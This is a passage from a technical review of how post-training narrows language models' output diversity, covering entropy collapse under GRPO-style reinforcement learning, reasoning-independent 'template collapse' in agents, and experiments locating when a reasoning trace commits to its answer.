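Three summarization tasks are an exception. Without reasoning, the final Think model's SBERT diversity doubled on summaries of Reddit posts, from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. It also rose from 0.091 to 0.220 on CNN and Daily Mail articles and from 0.092 to 0.167 on a set of BBC articles. Quality fell sharply in all three, so much of the new variety may again come from poor summaries. Across the other twelve tasks, diversity averaged 0.118 both with and without reasoning. For most tasks, then, the conclusion holds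 that the narrowness comes from what the model has learned and not from writing out its reasoning.

Without reasoning, accuracy fell by 18 points on grade-school mathematics and by about 32 on geometry. Many answers were evidently not settled before the reasoning began, even though the reasoning did not change the average variety of the answers.

### Data or method

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that data composition determines the collapse in variety. Their comparison can't quite establish this, because the Think and Instruct lineages differ in their prompts, answer format and starting point as well as in the number of teachers. The two lineages also end with nearly the same level of variety. In their discussion, they propose more cautiously that data determine when and how sharply variety falls, but not how far.

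Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on sets of about 200,000 short stories, each covering 5, 14 or 48 topics in equal proportions, and kept the method and amount of data the same. Under ordinary SFT, the variety of topics in the model's stories followed that of the training set. The same happened when they varied the storytelling persona. This is direct evidence that SFT copies the range of meanings in its data.

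*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) extends the point to reasoning. With the number of SFT examples held fixed, a small Qwen3 model trained on examples from twelve teachers had a higher pass@64 after reinforcement learning than one trained on examples from a single teacher. Pass@64 is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. Choosing examples that solve problems in different ways gave a similar benefit, even when they all came from one teacher, so the variety of solutions seems to matter more than the number of teachers. Narrowing during SFT may be hard to undo. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, found that SFT on reasoning tasks raised accuracy on the first attempt but lowered success over many attempts, and that later reinforcement learning did not reverse the loss.

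None of this clears the training methods. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward narrows outputs by itself. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the first two are correct. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the average reward J is 0.9. For a model that assigns each answer a score and converts the scores to probabilities in the usual way, training changes the score of answer i in proportion to

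pᵢ(rᵢ − J),

where pᵢ is the answer's probability and rᵢ its reward. The changes are +0.06, +0.03 and −0.09. The more common correct answer gains twice as fast as the other one, although both are equally good, and its lead grows.

The paper's remedy is to divide each reward by the answer's probability, pᵢ. In the example, this turns the changes into −0.2, +0.4 and −0.2, which pulls the two correct answers towards equal shares. Data and method can both narrow a model's outputs, and the Olmo 3 results fit a mixture of the two.

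### Keeping the range of meanings from pretraining

Springer and colleagues propose a remedy based on splitting a response into two choices. Write z for what a response is about, such as its setting and characters, and y for the text itself. Then

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over all possible subjects z. R is how often the model picks each subject for prompt x, and Q is how it writes once it has picked one. SFT is meant to improve Q, but it also replaces the broad R from pretraining with the narrow R of the fine-tuning data.

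The method adds short tags to each pretraining passage that describe its topic, setting and other features. The SFT responses also carry tags, but SFT does not train the model to predict them, so the model's habits in choosing tags stay roughly as they were after pretraining. When the finished model answers a prompt, it writes tags first and then a response that matches them. Asked for a story that begins "Once upon a time", a model with ordinary SFT wrote about a girl named Alice in a tiny cottage, while a model trained with the new method wrote about a young woman named Amira in Baghdad.

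They trained models of three sizes from scratch and had a judge model label eight features of each story. The scores below are the average entropy of those labels.

| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| SFT with preserved tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| The same, but writing no tags when answering | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

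At the largest size, the method recovered about 85% of the lost variety with almost no change in average benchmark accuracy. At the smaller sizes, it recovered 73% and 56%. The method needs tags from the start of pretraining, so it cannot repair existing base models. A 1-billion-parameter model with ordinary pretraining reached only 7.06.

This partly conflicts with Karouzos and colleagues' suggestion that the final level of variety is hard to raise without changing the training objective. But Springer and colleagues stopped after SFT, so it is unknown whether the gain would survive preference training. In Olmo 3, DPO removed much of the variety that broader SFT data had preserved. The two studies agree that changing how a model answers is not a general solution. In a separate comparison of released Qwen and Llama models, asking for several different stories at once raised variety, but not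 to the base models' level.

The remedy also combines high variety with early commitment. A model that writes its tags first chooses its subject before starting the story. Its stories vary more from one sample to the next because it makes that choice early and from a wide range of subjects.

### A claim that RLHF makes no difference

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, studied 17 models and concluded that RLHF does not worsen the distortion of a model's style. For each of 24 features, such as headers, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", the study divided the frequency in model output by the frequency in human text. It compared only four pairs of models before and after post-training. The average ratio rose in three pairs, from 8 to 105 in the most extreme case, and fell slightly in the fourth. None of the differences was statistically significant (p-values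 from 0.26 to 0.89).

With so few pairs and such uneven results, the lack of significance is very weak evidence of no effect. Mahapatra identifies only two of the pairs as having had RLHF, and both compare a base model with a finished one, so they cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of the SFT before it. The measure also doesn't test how varied a model's outputs are, since a model that repeated one human-sounding paragraph forever could score well on it. The result therefore doesn't contradict the losses that Karouzos and colleagues found during DPO.

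### Recurring spans as a plan

All of these measures compare finished answers and don't show where in the text the similarity lies. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Predicting vs. Acting*, which provides the most direct early evidence that post-training fixes the layout of a text in advance. They sampled 100 responses to each of 80 prompts from base models and from models after RLHF. To find what the responses had in common, they used MAFFT, a program biologists use to line up DNA and protein sequences. It inserts gaps so that matching stretches fall at the same position even when the text between them differs in length.

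They define an anchor span as a stretch of at least 30 characters that appears at the same aligned position in at least 20% of the responses. The RLHF models produced several per prompt, usually in the same order, with more varied text in between. The base models' responses showed no such structure. Overlap was highest at the beginning and the end, so responses that differed in the middle tended to become similar again. Conjecture had noticed similar recurring endings after making a few edits by hand.

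Low variety alone does not explain the pattern. Li and colleagues sampled more cautiously from the base models until the base and RLHF models produced similar proportions of unique word sequences. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, 49% of the base model's four-token sequences were unique, compared with 44% for the RLHF version. Even then, the most common ten-token sequence for a prompt appeared in about 60% of the RLHF responses on average, nearly twice the share for the base model.

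This evidence doesn't show that the spans are a plan. Some of the layout comes from the prompt. One prompt asks for an explanation of gene editing, then its applications, then its ethical implications, and any competent answer would probably follow that order. Li and colleagues looked for planning inside the model by training a linear predictor to read upcoming tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model's internal activations. The predictor worked better on the RLHF model's own text than on the base model's, but it looked at most three tokens beyond the next one, which is far too short a distance to reveal an essay's outline. Predictable text is also easier to predict whether or not the model plans. The comparison included no model with SFT alone, so the spans may come from SFT rather than RLHF.

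A fixed layout leaves the content largely open. A model could answer every question about a proposed tram line with an introduction, some benefits, some costs and a verdict, and still support the tram in only half its answers. The PRISM answers that contradict each other but are very similar by the SBERT measure may be an example. A model can also reach the same verdict every time while arranging its arguments differently. Layout may also be harder to vary than wording. According to *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, the emotional arc and type of opening in a model's stories still collapse under training methods designed to preserve diversity.

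Neither Li and colleagues nor the later diversity studies gave a model a correction partway through an answer. To test this, an experimenter could insert between two anchor spans a fact that should reverse the verdict, let the model continue, and record separately whether the later spans return and whether the verdict changes. If the familiar closing returned with a new verdict, only the layout would be fixed. As in the earlier experiment with random text, the models' certainty depended on the preceding text. The RLHF models gave their top token an average probability of nearly 0.9 when continuing their own text, but on human-written text they were about as uncertain as the base models, or slightly more so.

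## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers and the fall in entropy

In the Olmo 3 models, reinforcement learning removed far less variety than SFT did. But studies that track next-token probabilities during RLVR often find that entropy falls almost to zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. Both findings can hold because the Olmo 3 figures compare the meanings of finished answers, not next-token probabilities. Collapse is common under standard settings, but small changes to the training algorithm can prevent it with little effect on mathematical accuracy. Entropy is also a poor measure of responsiveness, because an agent's reasoning can stay varied while depending less and less on the input.

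### One round of training

A widely used RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. A program checks each final answer and assigns a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the response did than the rest of its group.
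4. It raises the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in responses with a negative one.

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, give the advantage of a response with reward R as

A = (R − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If six of eight responses are right, each right one has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of about −1.73. If only two are right, each right one gets about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training reinforces a correct response more strongly when correct responses are rare. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update.

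Every token in a response shares the same advantage, so when a response takes a wrong turn, goes back and ends with the right answer, training reinforces the wrong turn along with the repair. Over many responses, training should still make the wrong turn less likely, because responses that contain it fail more often.

GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of responses, and it limits how far they can move a token's probability. Once a token in a right answer has become 1.2 times as likely as it was when the model wrote the batch, it has no further effect on training. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach this limit, since 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1, but a token at 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. The limit therefore mainly restricts how much training can raise the probability of rare tokens that lead to right answers. There is also a lower limit, so training stops reducing the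 probability of a token in a wrong answer once it falls to, usually, 0.8 times its original value.

### Why entropy usually falls

Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, so the entropy is 0.50 nats. A simplified update multiplies each probability by exp(A), where A is the token's reward minus the average reward, then rescales them to sum to one.

| | The likely token is right | The rare token is right |
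|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Advantages (likely, rare) | 0.2, −0.8 | −0.2, 0.8 |
| New probabilities (likely, rare) | 0.92, 0.08 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| New entropy (nats) | 0.29 | 0.67 |

The general rule takes only a few steps to derive. Multiplying a token's probability by exp(A) is the same as adding A to the score from which the model calculates it. If an update changes each score by a small amount Δzᵢ, then probability pᵢ changes by about pᵢ(Δzᵢ − m), where m is the average change in score, weighted by probability. The changes in probability add up to zero, so substituting them into the formula for entropy leaves

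ΔH ≈ −Σ pᵢ(Δzᵢ − m) ln pᵢ = −Cov(ln p, Δz).

When tokens that were already likely get the larger increases, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. In the example, the formula predicts an entropy change of −0.22 nats when the likely token is right and +0.22 when the rare one is. The actual changes are −0.21 and +0.17. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derived this relation and found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, which accounts for the steady fall in entropy.

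Wrong answers also affect entropy. Hao and colleagues show that entropy falls when training makes a likely token more probable or a rare token less probable, and rises when training does the opposite. A token counts as likely if its probability exceeds exp(−H), or one divided by the branching factor at that step.

When the right token starts out rare, the rise in entropy is also temporary. Repeating the update in the example raises the right token's probability from 0.20 to 0.40, 0.65 and then 0.83, while entropy goes from 0.50 to 0.67, 0.65 and then 0.45. By then the model favors the right token, and more training will make that token almost certain. Low entropy at the end of training can therefore follow a large change in which token the model favors.

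Predicting these changes in a real model is harder. Hao and colleagues found almost no correlation (at most 0.05) between actual changes in entropy and the covariance calculated from advantages during training, while their own formula reached about 0.4. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 for the covariance, with the right direction in 42 of 44 cases. The results probably differ because Yu and colleagues used the measured changes in scores between saved checkpoints. Once those changes are known, the relation is close to a mathematical identity, and the difficult part is predicting how the rewards will change the scores.

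The limits on probability changes contribute to the fall in entropy but do not fully explain it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that removing the upper limit raised entropy, removing the lower one reduced it, and training on true rewards separately pushed it down. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with eight updates per batch and with one. With a single update, the limits never apply because the probabilities have not yet moved. In both versions, entropy still started at about 0.25 nats, dropped sharply within 50 training steps and approached zero.

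### Whether accuracy has to cost entropy

Cui and colleagues trained eleven models from four families without protecting their entropy. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. The relation between performance R and entropy H fitted the curve

R = −a · exp(H) + b,

where a and b are constants for each model. Since exp(H) is the branching factor, every extra point of performance uses up the same amount of it. At zero entropy exp(H) equals 1, so performance can't rise above b − a. Constants fitted to the first 36 updates predicted performance over the next 200 with a typical error of about 1%.

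Two quantities that change quickly at first and then level off can fit such a curve even if neither affects the other, so the fit alone doesn't show that models trade entropy for performance, as Cui and colleagues conclude. Results from their own remedy, KL-Cov, which penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance, are also evidence against a fixed relation between the two. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), their page in the documentation of a training library, KL-Cov raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 45.8% to 52.2%. It could also keep entropy more than ten times higher than the level at which it settled under ordinary GRPO.

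Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on about 17,000 problems under many settings. In one run, they added an entropy bonus that applied only when entropy fell below its starting level.

| Training | Entropy (nats) | Mathematics accuracy (%) | Mathematics pass@64 (%) | Coding accuracy (%) |
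|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4 | 68.4 | 3.6 |
| Standard GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 12.4 |
| Upper limit raised from 1.2 to 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 5.9 |
| Entropy held near its starting level | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 6.3 |
| No tokens with positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 | 3.6 |
| No tokens with negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 | 10.9 |

Holding entropy near its starting level did not reduce mathematics accuracy, so the gain in accuracy did not depend on lowering entropy. Raising the upper limit slightly left entropy thirty times higher and lowered mathematics accuracy by only one point. Even the model that learned only from its wrong answers more than doubled its accuracy. The final entropy of an RLVR model therefore depends heavily on choices that barely affect its mathematical ability.

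Coding is an exception. Standard GRPO more than tripled coding accuracy, even though none of the runs trained on code, while the versions with higher entropy gained much less or nothing. Across the runs, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.89 for coding but +0.63 for following instructions, so neither high nor low entropy is best for every task.

Models whose entropy collapsed severely also tended to be overconfident. Jin and colleagues compared the average log probability per token in right and wrong responses. Before training, the right responses generally scored higher. GRPO raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap, so the model's confidence became a less reliable sign of whether it was right. The problem grew when training penalized entropy and shrank when training rewarded it. Jin and colleagues gave the models no new evidence, so the results don't show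 whether this overconfidence makes them revise their beliefs too little. Probability per token also reflects the model's confidence in its wording, as well as in its answer.

Xu and colleagues prevent collapse by balancing the updates that raise entropy against those that lower it. For each batch, they estimate the total rise U and the total fall D, and calculate

λ = (D − U) / (D + U).

The method then multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the entropy-lowering ones by 1 − λ. If D is 3 and U is 1, λ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B this kept entropy stable, and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks reached 52.4%, compared with 45.5% for standard GRPO, which makes eight updates per batch, and 50.1% for GRPO with one. Most of the improvement over standard GRPO therefore came from making only one update per batch. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME,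 a US mathematics competition, balancing raised pass@64 from 66.5% to 68.4%, a gain of about half a problem.

### What an average hides

Yu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with six RLVR methods and found that the methods' accuracy ranking did not match their entropy ranking. One method, GTPO, reduced entropy to close to zero within the first quarter of training, but the 7-billion-parameter model trained with it still improved from 36.0% to 71.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The same model trained with standard GRPO reached 71.8%.

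Average entropy falls partly because training makes right responses more common, and right responses have lower entropy than wrong ones. Yu and colleagues found this difference in all 12 trained models, and it was statistically clear in 10 of them when they compared answers to the same questions. For example, if wrong responses average 0.5 nats and right ones 0.3, raising the share of right responses from 40% to 80% lowers the overall average from 0.42 to 0.34, even if neither kind of response becomes less varied.

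Useful variety can shrink at the same time. Yu and colleagues grouped correct solutions by mathematical strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies for each problem. That number fell for every model with a usable result, to between 83.7% and 99.9% of its earlier value. It fell most with GTPO, and pass@64 for the larger GTPO model dropped from 94.8% to 89.6%. They trained each model only once, so small differences between methods mean little.

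The same experiments show that protecting entropy does not guarantee stable training. Clip-Cov, another remedy from Cui and colleagues, excludes some of the tokens with the highest covariance from each update. In one run that used it, accuracy fell almost to zero within 400 steps as responses ran to the length limit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, reports that Clip-Cov slows collapse but does not always prevent it, and that low entropy was sometimes a sign of productive learning.

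Entropy also varies widely within a response. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured it at more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at just over half of the tokens and above 0.672 nats at the top fifth. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.693 nats. The lowest-entropy tokens mostly finished words, formulas or pieces of code. The highest-entropy tokens, which Wang, Yu and colleagues call forking tokens, included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "thus", and often set the direction of the reasoning that followed.

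To test how much these tokens matter, they changed the sampling temperature separately at the forks and at the other tokens. Lowering it at the forks reduced accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. They then restricted RLVR updates to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with training on every token, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 66.6% to 70.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model, from 61.4% to 64.4% at 14 billion, and from 53.7% to 54.2% at 8 billion. Training the smallest model on only the other 80% made it much worse.

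After 1,360 steps of RLVR, about 87% of the highest-entropy positions were the same as in the base model, and the most uncertain positions tended to become more uncertain. But these runs used the upper limit of 1.28, which limits the loss of entropy, so they don't show whether standard GRPO would also keep those positions uncertain.

For early commitment, which tokens have high entropy matters more than the average. Entropy could fall on the tokens that finish words and equations but stay high where the model can either carry on or write "wait". But the choice of connecting word may not change the answer. "So" and "thus" may lead to the same conclusion, and "wait" may introduce a check that only confirms the original result. Finding out whether RLVR makes a model better at repairing its mistakes therefore requires a separate test.

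### Reasoning that stops depending on the input

Entropy during RLVR measures how varied a model's outputs are within each situation, but not how much they depend on the situation. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in agents, which are models that act in an environment over one or more turns. They used the mutual information between everything in the agent's context before a turn and the reasoning it writes next. Entropy can stay high during training while this mutual information falls towards zero, which they call template collapse. In a puzzle about pushing boxes, for instance, an agent might word its reasoning differently every time but still write that it will avoid the walls and move the nearest box, whatever the layout.

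Mutual information is impractical to calculate exactly for long texts, so they use a matching test. For a batch of P prompts, they calculate the probability the model assigns to each piece of the agent's reasoning after each prompt. The score is the share of pieces that are most probable after the prompt they were written for. If the reasoning fits every prompt equally well, the score is 1/P, or 12.5% for eight prompts. A second version compares the reasoning's log probability after its own prompt with its log probability under an even mixture of all the prompts.

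The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B for up to 400 rounds of 128 trajectories each. The seven environments included the box puzzle (Sokoban), a slippery frozen lake, mathematics questions, web search, online shopping and programming. Without a remedy, the matching score fell early in training while entropy stayed high, and success rates fell only later. Across runs with different settings, one version of the information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. The information measure is the better guide to success, but its correlation is moderate and leaves most of the differences between runs unexplained.

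Wang, Gui and colleagues trace the problem to prompts on which every attempt earns nearly the same reward. The advantages are then close to zero, so the model learns little about the task. The training objective also includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model and a bonus for entropy, which act with the same strength on every prompt. When they dominate, the model can learn to produce varied, fluent text that has little to do with the prompt. Measurements of the updates fit this account, since the part due to the task grew with the variation in reward while the part due to the penalty and bonus stayed flat.

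They tested the explanation by training four models on Sokoban. At each step, they ranked the prompts by how much reward varied between attempts and trained each model on a different quarter of the ranking.

| Variation in reward | Success (%) | Information measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 21.1 | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5 | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7 | 0.81 | 1.41 |
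| Lowest quarter | 11.0 | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The models trained on the highest and lowest quarters have similar entropy, but the one trained on the lowest quarter succeeds about half as often, and its reasoning depends less on the puzzle. Anyone monitoring only entropy would miss most of this difference. The experiment does not prove that generic reasoning caused the lower success, because a model also learns little about the task from prompts on which all its attempts do equally well, and this alone would reduce success.

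"Collapse" may also be too strong for some of the results. In another Sokoban test, the run without a remedy had a matching score of 54% at its best point, compared with 84% for a run with the remedy. With eight prompts per batch, 54% is still far above chance, so the reasoning still depended on the puzzle, though it was less specific to it.

A high matching score doesn't guarantee useful reasoning either. In the same tests, the run that solved the most puzzles (45%) had the lowest matching score (36%), and the run that solved the fewest (16%) had the highest (91%). An agent could score well by copying the positions of the boxes into its reasoning and then ignoring them. It could also score poorly by writing generic reasoning but still choose actions that suit the puzzle, because the score covers only the reasoning.

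The proposed remedy is to train only on prompts where the agent's attempts earn clearly different rewards. In each round, the algorithm ranks the prompts by reward variance and keeps the top ones that together account for 90% of the total. In one Sokoban run, this left an average of 3.2 of the 8 prompts. With PPO, the remedy raised the best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on the frozen lake. It made almost no difference on mathematics questions and a number game, where success already exceeded 90%. The exact size of the Sokoban gain is uncertain, because it varied between 8 and 20 points in comparable tests. With GRPO, the remedy lowered success on the frozen lake by 3 points. The variance there was similar across prompts, so the filter discarded prompts nearly as informative as those it kept.

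## When a reasoning trace settles on its answer

Researchers have three main ways to find when, within a single run, a model's answer stops changing. Entropy and mutual information don't show this, because they describe how outputs vary across many runs. In models trained to reason at length, these three methods often show the answer settling with half or more of the text still to come. Most of these experiments cover only models that have already had post-training, so they cannot show whether post-training made answers settle earlier. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared three training stages of one model and found that correct answers settled late at every stage. Even a settled answer can change, since a single inserted sentence can overturn a choice that a model holds with 95% confidence.

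### Three tests of commitment

- **Resampling** keeps the text up to a chosen point, has the model write many new continuations from there, and counts their final answers. It shows where the trace is heading.
- **Forced answering**, introduced earlier, shows what the model would answer if it had to stop at that point.
- **Probing** uses a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing the text. It shows what an observer could work out from those numbers.

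These tests can give different results for the same trace. Suppose a model is checking whether 1,001 is prime and has found that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it. If an experimenter forces it to answer now, it will probably say yes. If the experimenter resamples the rest of the trace instead, in almost every continuation the model will try 7, find that it divides 1,001, and answer no. The model would therefore appear to lean towards the wrong answer under forced answering but to have nearly settled on the right one under resampling.

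Resampling also obeys a rule that forced answering does not. Let q be the share of continuations from the current prefix that end in answer A, and q(w) the share after the model adds token w. Then

q = Σ P(w) · q(w),

where P(w) is the probability of each next token. A share of 50% may become 80% or 20% after the next sentence, but the possible changes always average out to zero. This is why the branching-factor resampling test, as described, could not have lowered average accuracy. Forced answers can get worse and then better again as the reasoning goes on.

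q ends at 0 or 1 in every run, so its squared changes over a run add up, on average, to q₀(1 − q₀), where q₀ is the share at the start. Two models that start from an even split therefore have the same average total, 0.25, and differ only in when the changes happen.

The three tests usually give the model no new information, so an answer that has settled under all three might still change if a user corrected it.

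### Forking points

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) developed the resampling test on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They first had the model write one answer, always taking the most probable token. At every position in that answer, they tried each token with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations from each, and weighted the final answers by the token's probability. A forking point is a position where the distribution of final answers suddenly shifts.

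In one example, the question was about an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Before the 34th token, the model was unsure who she was, but its continuations most often ended in the correct answer, Robin Tunney. The model then wrote "Mia" as the 34th token, and after that nearly every continuation ended in Mia Sara, an actress born on June 19, 1967. The next reasoning step made a second error by placing Mia Sara in a film she was not in.

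With 30 questions per task, Bigelow and colleagues found at least one such fork in 63% of answers to a letter puzzle, 43% of answers to MMLU exam questions, about 30% of answers in two mathematics sets and a trivia set, 7% of stories and none of the answers to a coin-flip puzzle. Some forks occurred at tokens that seem unimportant. In one word problem, the most common final answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it did not.

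The method used about a million tokens for each answer analysed, which kept the samples small. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) showed that much of the apparent movement in such data is noise. If half of all continuations would end in A, a sample of 20 will typically miss that figure by about 11 percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 by less than 2. With 1,000 continuations at each position, the curves became smooth apart from a few sharp forks. The disagreement between separate batches of samples also shrank almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, as sampling theory predicts.

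To reduce the number of samples needed, they locate the sharp changes statistically and average the estimates at neighbouring positions between them. With measurements at every fourth token, this made 5 samples per position about as accurate as 25. At the largest forks, however, the averaged estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones.

They tested it on 100 multiple-choice questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model and a reasoning-distilled model of the same size. Both models have had post-training. Bigelow and colleagues resampled one at every token and the other at every sentence, so the results do not show which commits earlier. But the saving makes it more practical to run the test on both a base model and its post-trained version.

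### The commitment boundary

Forced answering takes less compute because the model writes only a short answer each time the trace is cut. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut reasoning traces after every sentence, added the marker that ends the reasoning, and had the model complete the sentence "Therefore, the final answer is". At each cut i they recorded the answer and pᵢ, the probability of the most likely first token. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that produces the largest rise in this probability, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

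The models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B, and the tasks covered mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence usually took the model from no clear answer to its final one. The boundary came after 43–68% of the reasoning tokens in gpt-oss-20b but after only 13–23% in Gemma. Its position depended more on the model family than on the task.

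The evidence for a sharp transition is the ratio of 4.6, not the existence of a boundary, because every trace has a largest rise. The selection of traces probably inflates that ratio. Scalena and colleagues dropped traces in which reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5, so every remaining trace has a substantial rise somewhere. They also dropped problems that the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, which removed the cases where it would have committed earliest.

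The three families also differ in architecture, pretraining data and post-training, and the study included no base models. Gemma's early boundary could come from any of these differences. It could also come from style, since a model that adds a long check after finding its answer will have an early boundary even if it needs as many tokens as the other models to find that answer.

Before the boundary, the models did change answers rather than lock onto their first confident guess. Many gpt-oss-20b traces on mathematics problems passed through one or more answers that the model later dropped, although it had given them an average probability of 0.69. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens against 306). Separate traces of the same problem also tended to pass through the same discarded answers.

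To test whether the text after the boundary matters, Scalena and colleagues changed some numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics by up to 5 in either direction. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

| Where the numbers changed | 20% of numbers changed | 50% of numbers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the boundary | 61% | 27% |
| After the boundary | 95% | 72% |

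They call the later text epiphenomenal, meaning that it has almost no effect on the answer. The comparison is somewhat unfair because when they damaged the earlier text, they also removed everything after the boundary and made the model answer immediately, so it had no chance to notice and repair the damage. When half of the later numbers were wrong, the answer changed in 28% of cases even though the original working was intact. The later text may seem to have no effect mainly because it normally agrees with the answer already reached.

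An experiment in stopping the reasoning early supports the same conclusion. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect when the model had reached its final answer. On mathematics problems, stopping at the first detection saved 39% of the reasoning tokens but kept only 89% of the full accuracy. Waiting for five detections in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. Either the probe often fired too soon or some of the later text was useful.

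### Answers readable before the reasoning begins

Researchers can also probe for the answer before the model has written any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They took the activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged them separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and the probe scores a new question by how closely its activations align with that direction.

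The table gives the range across the five models. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last two columns come from a separate test on questions the model had answered correctly. In that test, Cox and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with either an ellipsis or a subtly altered version that implied the opposite answer.

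| Task | Probe AUC | Answers changed, reasoning removed (%) | Answers changed, misleading reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14 | 52–78 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2 | 10–38 |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52 | 16–54 |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20 | 18–40 |

On anachronisms, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began, and the models could usually reach it without the reasoning. Yet misleading reasoning overturned the answer in more than half of the cases for every model, so an answer that is predictable from the start can still be easy to change.

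A probe learns which answer usually follows a given internal state when the model goes on to write its own reasoning. Its training doesn't include cases where different text follows that state. A probe could therefore predict the answers of the sharp and responsive model described earlier very well, even though a correction would change that model's answer nearly every time.

The misleading reasoning led the models to change right answers to wrong ones. This shows that their answers could be influenced, but they would have done better to ignore the bad arguments and keep the right answers.

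Cox and colleagues also tested whether the probe's direction affects the answer. They steered the model by adding a multiple of that direction to its activations at every token after the prompt. This changed answers more often than adding an equally large vector in a random direction. In one case, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to defend its new answer. But the steering continued while the model was writing its answer, so part of the effect may come from making the words "yes" or "no" more likely rather than from changing an earlier decision.

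The results were much weaker on gpt-oss-20b, which has had reinforcement learning on reasoning. The probe's AUC was considerably lower on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed hardly any more answers than a random push. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out the answer mainly in the reasoning itself. If so, this kind of post-training would delay commitment. But gpt-oss-20b differs from the Gemma and Qwen models in many ways besides its training method, and steering may have failed only because it pushed in the wrong direction or at the wrong layer.

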